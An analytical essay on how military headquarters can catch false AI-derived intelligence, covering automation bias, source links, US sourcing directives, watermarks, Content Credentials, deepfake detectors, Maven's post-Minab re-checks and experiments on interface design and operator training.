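A reviewer with evidence, time, doubt and authority may still not know what the alternatives were. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes this problem. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the others, and the commander can only approve or reject the one that remains.

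For the Chinese ship, the difference is between a report of "nuclear components" and one of "probably nuclear components, possibly ordinary machine parts". The second shows a reviewer what to check. A reviewer given the first can still reject it, but has to think of the alternative without help.

Talbert's main example is a training exercise in which an AI system monitored hotel cameras. A role-player left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise, and the system gave that camera's footage a low priority. When another sensor later suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the role-player's uneven walk. The software had hidden the relevant footage, but the analyst found it because the recording still existed and the other sensor gave the analyst a reason to look.

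The claim that the choice disappears is too strong as a general rule. The 1979 display also showed only one account of events, and officers rejected it because they had other data. Human staffs have also always filtered information for commanders, and Talbert agrees that the problem predates AI. The article reports no experiment comparing reviewers who see one option with reviewers who see several.

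The line between the trap and automation bias is also less clear than Talbert suggests. Talbert classifies the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a failure to weigh visible alternatives. But the crew that shot down the British Tornado was missing some of its communications, so it may have seen little to suggest that a friendly aircraft was approaching.

### False reports before AI

Schneider told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed before AI, which is a fair reply to anyone who compares AI with a perfect human staff. The Niger forgeries and the Belgrade embassy bombing involved no AI. If AI makes fewer false reports than the analysts it assists, a headquarters could be safer with it even if reviewers catch a smaller share of those reports, but no public study compares how often AI and analysts make false reports.

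Schneider was not dismissing the problem, but errors from a shared chatbot can be harder for a reviewer to notice than errors analysts make separately. Two analysts who work separately may make different mistakes, and a commander who sees them disagree has a reason to look further. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong about 1% of the time, and they may not give the same wrong answer. If both put the same question to the same chatbot and accept its reply, they could be wrong together nearly 10% of the time. The commander would see two analysts in agreement and have less reason to ask for a check.

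## Checking where information came from

A commander who knew that two analysts had put the same question to the same chatbot would count their agreement as one opinion. Reading the reports closely would not reveal the shared source, so someone has to record where the information came from before the reports arrive. These records also help when time is short, because an officer can follow a link in seconds and a computer can verify a digital signature even faster.

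Several measures of this kind exist or are in development. None deals with all four sources of false information.

| Measure | Invented by a model | Forged | Misread | Out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the raw source | Yes | Seldom | If someone reads the source | If the source shows its date |
| Label on AI-derived text | Warning only | No | Warning only | No |
| Second collection method | Yes | Usually | Yes | If it is recent |
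| Signed capture | No | If genuine items normally carry signatures | No | Shows the date only |
| Automated detector | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Automatic re-check of records | Sometimes | Seldom | Sometimes | If newer data exists |

### From each claim back to its source

Suppose a language model summarises ten intercepts, each stored under a number. The software can require the model to attach to every sentence an intercept number and the exact words the sentence is based on. A program that doesn't use AI then checks that an intercept with that number exists and contains those words. The check fails if the model has invented either an eleventh intercept or a quotation.

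The test can't establish that the quoted words support the sentence. A model that misreads an abbreviation in a cargo manifest will still link to a real line of the manifest, and someone has to read that line to notice the mistake. But the link makes the line quick to find and read, and at 20 seconds per link, a reader could check a fifteen-claim summary in five minutes.

Links to sources give less protection against forgery. In a report on Iraq's supposed uranium purchases, they would have led to the forged letters from Niger. That would still have been useful, because one letter, dated October 2000, bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, and a reader who saw only a summary could not have noticed this. Readers can also miss that data is old unless the link shows its age. A planner who saw that the imagery behind the Minab target was seven years old would at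 least have had a reason to ask for a newer picture.

### American sourcing rules

American intelligence agencies already have rules that require some of this. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued to set analytic standards, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate evidence from their own assumptions and judgements. The factors it lists for judging a source include possible deception and whether the information is still current, so it covers forged and outdated material as well as weak reasoning.

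Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources in endnotes and describe features of each source that affect its credibility. They can also add a summary of how strong the sources are as a whole and where they are weak. A companion standard, 206-01, covers the citation of publicly and commercially available information, including AI-generated material.

The current versions of both directives date from 2015, before chatbots, but they suit chatbots fairly well. An analyst who followed them would cite a ship's manifest only for what it contains, and would present any conclusion about the cargo as an inference. But the analyst writes the citation, and someone who trusts a chatbot's account of a manifest may sincerely cite the manifest without having read it. The endnote would then correctly identify where the information started but leave out the step at which it went wrong. A useful citation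 has to record the original document and each tool that handled the information.

The rules also apply only to finished analysis by intelligence agencies, whereas much of the material a military headquarters acts on is rougher and produced faster. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable. But Schuler cites CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

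### Labels that survive reformatting

American analysts mark each paragraph of a classified document with its level of secrecy, and anyone who copies the paragraph into a new document must copy the marking too. A marking for AI-derived statements could work the same way. It would have to be part of the text, or the software would have to copy it automatically, because hidden data attached to a file usually disappears when someone pastes the words elsewhere.

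Developers can also put a statistical watermark in the words themselves. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half, with a new division at each step. The model is adjusted to choose green tokens more often. A reader doesn't notice the difference, but software with the key can count the green tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would be 5.7 standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance in roughly one text in a hundred million.

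Rewriting weakens the mark. If a person or an unmarked model rephrases the text and the count falls to 110, the excess is only 1.4 standard deviations, and about one human text in 13 would score as high. Short texts are also difficult, because a one-line alert contains too few tokens to distinguish a high count from chance.

A watermark also shows only who chose a report's words, while an operator needs to know where its claims came from. It would flag a harmless report in which an analyst established a fact carefully and used a chatbot only to tidy the prose, but miss a risky one in which the analyst got the fact from a chatbot and wrote it up by hand. Marking the claim itself ("a chatbot identified this cargo") avoids this problem, though it relies on the analyst's honesty or on a log that the software keeps.

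Even an accurate label only warns the reader that a statement might be made up or based on a misreading. If nearly every report carries the same label, readers will probably stop noticing it. In Skitka's flight simulation, the word "Verify" made no difference to students when it appeared on every instruction.

### A second way of collecting

Corroboration means looking for the same fact using a different source, for example by photographing a port after an intercept has mentioned a shipment there. It can expose all four kinds of false information, including a misreading that studying the original report would not reveal.

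The value of a second source depends on how much more often it confirms true reports than false ones. Suppose an officer gives a report a 50% chance of being true. If a photograph would appear to confirm 80% of true reports and 5% of false ones, a confirming photograph raises the chance to 94%. If the second source only retells the first, it will agree whether the report is true or false, and the chance stays at 50%.

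The Niger affair included this second kind of agreement. Before obtaining the letters, American agencies received several reports about the uranium deal from a foreign intelligence service, and those reports drew on the same forgeries. Links back to the raw source would have shown that they repeated the same information. Searching the internet carries a similar risk. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online to check misinformation could become more inclined to believe it.

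A determined adversary can also deceive several collection methods at once. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies simulated an army group in south-east England with false radio traffic, dummy landing craft and reports from double agents. Such operations are expensive. Generative AI makes it cheaper to fake documents, voices and pictures, but it doesn't make it easier to make a false ship appear on someone else's radar.

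### How signed capture works

Content Credentials are an open standard for attaching a signed history to a picture, video or other file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, maintains it. With a camera that supports the standard, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The camera takes a picture and calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel.
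2. It writes a record containing the hash and details such as the time and the device. The record may include the location.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number that the camera stores in protected hardware. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but the public key can't produce new signatures.
4. It attaches a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches for the owner of the key.
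5. If someone later crops the picture in compatible software, the program adds a new signed record that describes the change and refers to the earlier one.
6. The recipient's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks the signature and the certificate.

If everything matches, the file has not changed since the last signature, and whoever signed it had the key. A match does not show that the scene was what it appeared to be. A camera will sign a photograph of an inflatable tank, or of a screen showing a generated image. It will also sign the wrong time if its clock is wrong. The genuine photograph of a burning fuel depot with a false caption would pass every step, unless the caption contradicted the signed time or place.

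The equipment can also fail. In September 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon Z6III's multiple-exposure function could be used to make the camera sign a picture that had not come from a signed capture. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued. An operator who relies on a valid signature is therefore trusting the camera's maker and the people who guard its keys, rather than the picture itself.

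A missing signature is weak evidence that an image is fake, because most cameras don't sign pictures, many websites and messaging services remove signatures from uploaded files, and screenshots don't keep them. Suppose that 5% of the genuine images reaching a headquarters still carry a signature, and no fakes do. If 1% of all images are fake, an unsigned image has a 1.05% chance of being fake. If 95% of genuine images were signed, the chance would be about 17%.

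An armed force can require signatures on everything from its own drones and satellites, though not on photographs taken by strangers. An unsigned image supposedly from one of those drones then deserves suspicion. Images should be signed as close to the sensor as possible, because a ground station that signs them on arrival will also sign any that someone altered on the way. Satellite images are harder to handle because software corrects, sharpens and joins them before an analyst sees them, and each program has to add its own record.

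In January 2025 the US National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom published guidance titled *Content Credentials*, which recommends the standard and encourages organisations to preserve the records as files move through their systems. The agencies acknowledge that credentials alone will not solve the problem. To deal with lost records, they describe "durable" credentials, which add an invisible watermark and a fingerprint. Software can use a reference in the watermark to find the original record in a database. The fingerprint summarises what the picture looks like, so unlike a hash it changes little when someone compresses the file. Software can use it to confirm that the recovered record belongs to that picture.

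### Automated detectors

When an image has no usable history, software can look for signs that a program generated it. This software performs poorly on material from the open internet. Kamali and colleagues report that the leading open-source detectors had F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.77 on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of images gathered from real use.

An F1 score combines precision (P), the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct, with recall (R), the share of fakes that the detector catches:

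F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. On an even mix of real and fake images, a program that called everything fake would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.67. Some of these detectors may therefore have been less useful than no detector, depending on the mix in the collection.

Detection results for satellite images seem more encouraging. *Deepfake Geography* trained two kinds of neural network on about 138,000 real and generated images. A vision transformer, which compares distant parts of an image, classified 95.11% of the test images correctly. A convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches, classified 87.02% correctly.

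But the test images came from the same two collections as the training images, and the fakes were made mainly with two older generators, StyleGAN2 and CycleGAN. The results show that a network can learn to recognize the output of generators it was trained on, but not how well it would detect fakes from a generator released last month or a genuine image from which a forger had removed one ship. The convolutional network also tended to mistake real images of deserts and cloudy ocean for fakes because they contain so little structure, and military analysts often have to watch such places.

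If one image in 100 were fake, a detector that was 95% accurate on both real and fake images would be right only about 16% of the time when it labeled an image fake. That label would still be much more informative than a person's judgment by eye. It would multiply the odds that an image is fake by 19, compared with about 2.4 for the American analysts before their training. At 70% accuracy, the multiplier would fall to 2.3, and the detector would no longer have an advantage.

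Detectors could well become less accurate, because many rely on very faint patterns. A generator often builds a large picture by enlarging a small one, which leaves regular traces in the finest detail. Compression discards that detail and resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so both can erase the traces without visibly changing the picture. Social media services do both by default. New generators are also a problem because each design leaves its own traces. Detectors trained on pictures from generative adversarial networks, an older family, frequently miss pictures from the diffusion models that have largely replaced them.

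A detector for fake images can't catch an invented sentence, a misread radar track or an outdated address. It is also another automated system whose output a busy operator may accept without checking. Kamali and colleagues conclude that no detector's output is sufficient on its own.

### Re-checking targets in Maven

After the strike on the school in Minab, the US military tried to make its targeting software, Maven, check its own inputs. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report of September 2026, says that Palantir, Central Command and the Pentagon office that runs Maven made dozens of modifications to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also brought more open-source information into targeting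 and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. According to Keating, Palantir intended Maven to re-check the intelligence before making a recommendation.

These changes target outdated records, and for that purpose the added outside information matters more than the re-check itself. A preliminary Central Command assessment, summarised in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, found that American intelligence maps did not show the building's conversion to civilian use. Software that compared the target record with those maps would have found no discrepancy. A comparison with a public map might have revealed one, and The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for automatic checks against services such as Google Maps.

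Such a check could save a lot of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 1,000 targets are out of date, and that the software flags eight of them along with 5% of the rest. Analysts would have about 58 targets to examine. At half an hour each, this would take 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. The software would still miss two outdated targets, and staff might examine those less carefully because it had not flagged them.

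Maven can't correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases, arguably for good reason, since software that could rewrite the official record could also spread its own mistakes through it. An analyst had already noted the change at Minab in 2019, but the note never reached the database either. If staff resolve a flag in Maven and nobody updates the database, the next planner who uses another system will still see the site listed as a naval facility.

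The re-check may catch some misreadings, provided it doesn't repeat them. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has changed a lot since those figures were collected, but a second look by the same image-recognition program would still be a weak check on the first. Forgeries are harder to catch than misreadings, and relying on public sources gives an adversary a new way to deceive the system, because someone who wants to protect a barracks could mark it as a school on a public map.

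No public test shows how many errors the modified system catches. The Pentagon has not released its investigation of the strike, and some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or incorrect intelligence could cause another.

### The criticism that targeting outruns authentication

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September, less than a week before the changes became public, argued that a person's approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the same coverage, gives the main concern as whether the person who decides has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

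The hearing was almost certainly the one that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The announcement lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a governance institute, a university ethics centre and the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. None represented the military or Palantir.

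The pace of the war gives their criticism some weight. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that 13,000 targets were struck in the first month and that former officials think the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the listed witnesses, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

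Thirteen thousand targets in a month is about 430 a day. If authenticating the intelligence behind each one took an hour, the work would occupy 54 people on eight-hour shifts. That is a large team, but a small one for a military that once used more than two thousand people in a single targeting cell. Ten hours per target would take about 540 people. On these rough numbers, authentication lags behind targeting because commanders have expanded targeting without expanding authentication. They could hire more reviewers, strike fewer targets, or shorten each check by having links and signatures in place before a target reaches the list.

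### The measures applied to the Chinese ship

The documents behind the false report about the Chinese ship are not public, so we can only infer how these measures would have affected it.

A link from each claim to its source could have stopped the error at the analyst's screen. If the chatbot invented the nuclear components, there would have been no line in the manifest to link to, and the software could have withheld the claim. If it misread a real entry, the link would have worked, and the outcome would have depended on whether the analyst opened it and understood the entry. The chatbot had also combined open sources with signals intelligence, so its conclusion may not have rested on any single line. In that case, the software should have presented the conclusion as an inference with several links, which would have warned the analyst to be careful.

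The next opportunity came when the analyst used AI to produce a standard report. Under the sourcing directives, if they applied to this kind of report, the analyst should have described the source of the identification and how uncertain it was. A marking that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have given every later reader the same information. Either would have given a supervisor or watch officer a reason to ask about the claim, though neither would have shown that it was false. The report's familiar format removed that reason. A watermark would have been less useful, because it would also have appeared in any accurate report that an analyst had formatted with AI.

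Officials discovered the mistake when they looked at the underlying intelligence. If the report had linked to that intelligence, the first careful reader at the headquarters that received it would probably have discovered the mistake before any aircraft took off. An automatic re-check like Maven's might also have found it, if the system had access to the manifest and did not misinterpret it in the same way.

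Content Credentials and image detectors would probably have made no difference. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone forged the manifest or a picture of the ship. A valid signature on the manifest would have made the report look more credible without making the chatbot's reading of the manifest more accurate.

A second collection method would have been the hardest measure to apply. A satellite can't show what is inside a ship's hold, and port records or photographs of the loading might have taken days to find, if they existed. Network Rail could check a bridge by sending someone to look at it, with a short delay, but the military would have had to board the ship to check this cargo.

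## Interfaces, training and review rules

If nobody can look inside a ship's hold, an operator has to decide how much to trust a machine-generated report of the cargo. Designers can influence that decision by changing what the software shows and when, and commanders can do so through training and rules for acting on reports. Researchers have tested several such measures, mostly on students or people recruited online, and usually without a deadline.

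A measure that makes people accept less false information often makes them accept less true information too. It is a clear improvement only if it helps them tell the two apart.

### Recording a judgement first

One simple change is to have operators write down their own assessment before they see the software's. People who see the software's answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Operators who have already committed to an answer should notice when the software's differs from theirs, which gives them a reason to check.

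Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in animal X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, while the other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it. The first group reported 71% of the abnormalities that the AI had flagged, compared with 65% for the second.

Where radiologists seldom disagree about the right answer, judging before seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Because the AI was right about 94% of the time, the loss would outweigh the gain overall. With so few radiologists, these differences could also be due to chance. The eight who judged first changed their minds in only about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI.

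Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first did not measurably slow people down, although speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a slowdown. In the alien puzzles, however, Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure took 55 seconds per puzzle when they answered first, instead of 41. In an hour, a person who answered first would finish a quarter fewer puzzles but accept about 12 flawed recommendations instead of 21.

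People who first reach a correct answer on their own sometimes abandon it after seeing an AI's wrong one. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness testimony. In the last case, a supposed AI gave an assessment of guilt that contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. Both groups then had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment. At that step, only 43% of those who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, and this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

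A headquarters could therefore record the operator's first judgement and ask someone else to review the case whenever the final report differs from it, because the first judgement may have been the most accurate.

The first judgement can also be wrong, and a matching AI recommendation then reinforces the error. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then trusted an AI's recommendation more if it matched. Police officers who already favour banning some football supporters might likewise trust a chatbot more if it supplied another reason for the ban.

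Operators also need a basis for a first judgement, which they could get by reading the raw material before the summary. There is some evidence that the order matters. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people's ratings more when they came before the reviews than after them. The reviews themselves had the same influence in either order. But if an analyst has to read all ten intercepts first, the summary no longer saves any time.

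### Steps that make people think

A "cognitive forcing" step interrupts users before they can accept an answer, to make them reason about it. Doctors and pilots have long used these steps, such as checklists and rules that require a doctor to consider an alternative diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer before seeing them.

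When the AI was wrong, people who faced one of these obstacles chose its ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time instead of 8%. People with no AI picked the right one 49% of the time on the same meals, so the obstacles restored slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

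Over all the meals, the obstacles made no difference, as people got 57% of ingredients right with them and 56% without. People did better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but the published averages imply that their accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. This suggests that they also rejected some good advice.

The three obstacles worked about equally well, so answering first had no proven advantage over a simple delay. But at 60 items an hour, a 30-second delay for each item would take up half of an operator's time, unless the operator used the delay to examine the item.

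A later test was less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each plan, another about what would happen if a step changed, and a third about both. The rest answered no questions.

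People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues write that these questions reduced over-reliance most effectively. However, the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with people who answered no questions. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate reviews than no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted the most flawed drafts. Armed forces should therefore not choose between such designs by asking operators which they prefer.

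### Showing uncertainty

Software can show how uncertain its output is with a percentage, with wording such as "I'm not sure, but", or by colouring the least certain words. This should help operators spend their limited time on the most likely mistakes.

Bo and colleagues (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested coloured words and other designs on about 400 people. Participants answered reasoning questions from an American law-school entrance test, saw advice from GPT-4o and could then change their answers. Half of the advice was wrong. In the coloured version, a word appeared in red if the model had given it a probability below about 37% (a log-probability below −1). The table covers only cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

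| How the advice appeared | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 44% | 71% |
| With doubtful words coloured | 38% | 52% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 37% | 58% |

Colouring the words made people more cautious about both right and wrong advice, although the 14-point fall for right advice could be chance. If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice do equal harm, colouring helps only when more than about 44% of contradicting advice is wrong (18p > 14(1 − p), where p is the share that is wrong and 18 is the point fall for wrong advice). If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 7%. On these figures, colouring could be worthwhile for reports that might lead to a boarding party being sent, but not for routine summaries.

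People also took longer to consider coloured advice, while the reminder added little time. In another task, participants estimated quantities, such as the number of chickpeas in a picture, and none of the designs clearly helped them tell good advice from bad.

The reminder's success is surprising, since adding "Verify" to every instruction did nothing for Skitka's students. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people handle false AI output and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Bo's participants saw the reminder only a few times, so its effect had little chance to fade. People may ignore even urgent warnings. In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues describe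 a Tesla driver who died in 2016 while watching a film, after ignoring several alerts to hold the steering wheel.

Blanchard and colleagues are more hopeful about telling people where a particular system tends to fail, which helped users catch errors in three kinds of task. An analyst can act on "this model often misreads abbreviations in cargo manifests" more easily than on "this model can make mistakes".

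Word probabilities are also an imperfect guide to truth. A model can split probability between two phrasings of a true statement, and it can assign a probability close to 1 to a false number copied from a forged letter. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), another review, lists displays of uncertainty among the measures that had no effect.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation should let the operator find flaws in the machine's reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer look well founded. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested both possibilities on 308 people, who answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a language model.

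| What came with the model's answer | People correct when the model was right | People correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources improved accuracy in both cases, which few other measures have done. The links added about 11 seconds per question when the model was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, probably because people stopped to resolve the contradiction.

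Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% if they didn't, though those who opened links may have been more careful anyway. Kim and colleagues used only real sources, most of them accurate. Links to invented documents could make a false answer more convincing, unless software checks the links first.

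People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. This partial protection will probably shrink as models become more coherent.

Other researchers have found that explanations can reduce misplaced trust. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), this happens only if the explanation makes checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A route drawn through a maze makes checking easier, because following the line is easier than finding a way through. A note that the cargo identification comes from line 14 of the manifest also makes checking easier. A paragraph on why Iran might want such a cargo does not, because it gives the reader more claims to check. This difference may also explain why explanations made the Israeli personnel in the replica targeting study more thoughtful.

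### Practice with failures

Operators can also experience a system's failures in training, before they depend on it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid alerted them to faults and diagnosed them. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

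In the test that followed, the aid eventually missed a fault. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students seem to have learned almost as much from a single failure during the test as the others had learned from the training.

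The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had experienced missing alarms had learned to watch for them, but not to check diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

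Military training has to include each kind of failure that staff are meant to catch. The American analysts' half-hour course covered only generated photographs. A fuller course would include an invented intercept, a forged letter, a misread manifest, an outdated address and a warning that never appears.

When the failures do match, practice can help considerably. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used a similar simulation with 88 students. A wrong diagnosis from the aid at the end of the session fooled nine of the students who had never seen it fail (20.4%), but only two of those who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start (4.5%). These counts are small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

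Among the students who worked for two hours, those who had seen the aid fail early opened 97% of the readings needed to check each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, without taking measurably longer. They also trusted the aid less for the rest of the session, even though it gave 20 correct diagnoses in a row. In some jobs, that lower trust could lead people to reject good advice.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These experiments are consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some trained students still made mistakes. Both experiments tested people within hours of the failure, so they don't show whether the benefit lasts for months.

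### Accountability for accuracy

People may check more if they expect to answer for their mistakes. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer omission and commission errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Making airline pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect in the earlier cockpit experiment, perhaps because they already felt responsible for their passengers.

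Payment can have a similar effect. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people who received payment and feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that paying people for accuracy made them override an AI more often, but they were still less willing to admit ignorance than people who had no AI advice. This matters because "unknown cargo" is sometimes the correct report.

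If an organisation punishes staff only for accepting false reports, they can protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, and they will miss true warnings. If it rewards the number of targets produced, staff have a reason not to check. A fairer accountability system would count both false reports accepted and true reports rejected, and would credit officers for asking for a check even if the report turned out to be true.

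Courts already hold some professionals responsible for checking AI output. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges in several countries have penalised lawyers for citing AI-invented cases in filings, treating this as a failure to verify rather than an excusable fault in the tool.

### Test fakes in live work

If experiencing one failure can teach people to watch for more, an organisation could stage failures regularly. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software displays a message that the weapon was a test if the screener flags the bag, and reports the miss if the screener passes it.

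A headquarters could add fabricated reports and pictures to its incoming material in the same way. Suppose 1,000 items arrive in a day, ten of them fake, and the staff add 50 test fakes. The share of fakes rises from 1% to about 5.7% (60 out of 1,050), so operators come across them far more often and have more reason to keep looking. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short periods of searching for frequent ones with feedback.

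The higher base rate is partly an artefact of the test items. At the untrained analysts' hit rate of 78% and false-alarm rate of 33%, about 12.5% of "fake" verdicts would be correct with the test items counted, but only about 2% once the software removes them, the same as before seeding. If seeding makes operators readier to say "fake", they will catch more forgeries but also reject more genuine items. Any improvement in their ability to tell the two apart would have to come from the feedback.

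Test items also let commanders measure how well their staff detect fakes. If operators catch 35 of the 50, their true detection rate is probably between about 57% and 83%. This estimate applies only to similar fakes, because some generators' pictures are much easier to spot than others'. A headquarters that tested with an easy generator would badly overrate its staff.

The main danger is that somebody mistakes a test for the real thing. An airport's software can reveal the test as soon as the screener decides, before anyone calls the police. A test intelligence report can spread further, because other staff can forward it, quote it or feed it to a chatbot that summarises the day's traffic. In 1979, simulated missiles appeared on a live warning display and caused a false alarm.

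If software blocked 999 of every 1,000 test items from leaving the operator's screen, a headquarters that used 50 a day would still release one about every 20 days. It would need a register of test items that other headquarters could check immediately. It should also stop the tests during a crisis and avoid any test item that could trigger an attack if it escaped.

Staff can also make the opposite mistake and take a real event for a test. When civilian controllers reported a hijacking to the American air defence sector in the north-east on 11 September 2001, the military first asked whether it was an exercise. Operators who expect tests may lose valuable seconds asking the same question. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on seeding fabricated intelligence into a military headquarters, so the case for doing so rests on studies of visual search and on simulations like Bahner's.

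### Rules for acting on a report

Organisations can limit the harm from a false report, even if the operator believes it, by requiring a second, independent source before any irreversible action. The British Post Office is an example of what can happen without such a check. According to Kahn and colleagues' 2024 brief, faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches.

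Such a rule also blocks some justified actions. Suppose that ten of 100 proposed operations rest on false reports, and that a second source would appear to confirm 80% of true reports and 5% of false ones. The rule would stop nine or ten of the operations based on false reports, but also 18 of the 90 based on true ones. Losing those 18 may be acceptable to avoid seizing the wrong ship, but not if some of them would have stopped an attack.

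A right to pause is less disruptive. Any member of staff could halt an operation for a fixed period without proving that the report was false. If five people each independently pause 5% of sound operations for ten minutes, they delay about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵) but cancel none. There was time for such a pause before the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, but it would not have helped the Patriot crew in Kuwait.

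Commanders can also give reviewers time to check reports by limiting how many each one handles in an hour, even when software produces more. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment in which people with 25 seconds disagreed with an AI's wrong predictions more often than people with 10 seconds. The limit creates a backlog, so someone has to decide which reports can wait. The limit also has to apply throughout the shift, since Swaroop's participants kept hurrying after the timer was gone.

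### What official texts require

Several international texts now mention automation bias by name, and Kahn and colleagues quote two of them in their 2026 study. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and by October 2024 it had the support of nearly 60 countries. The declaration is not legally binding, but it urges states to train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

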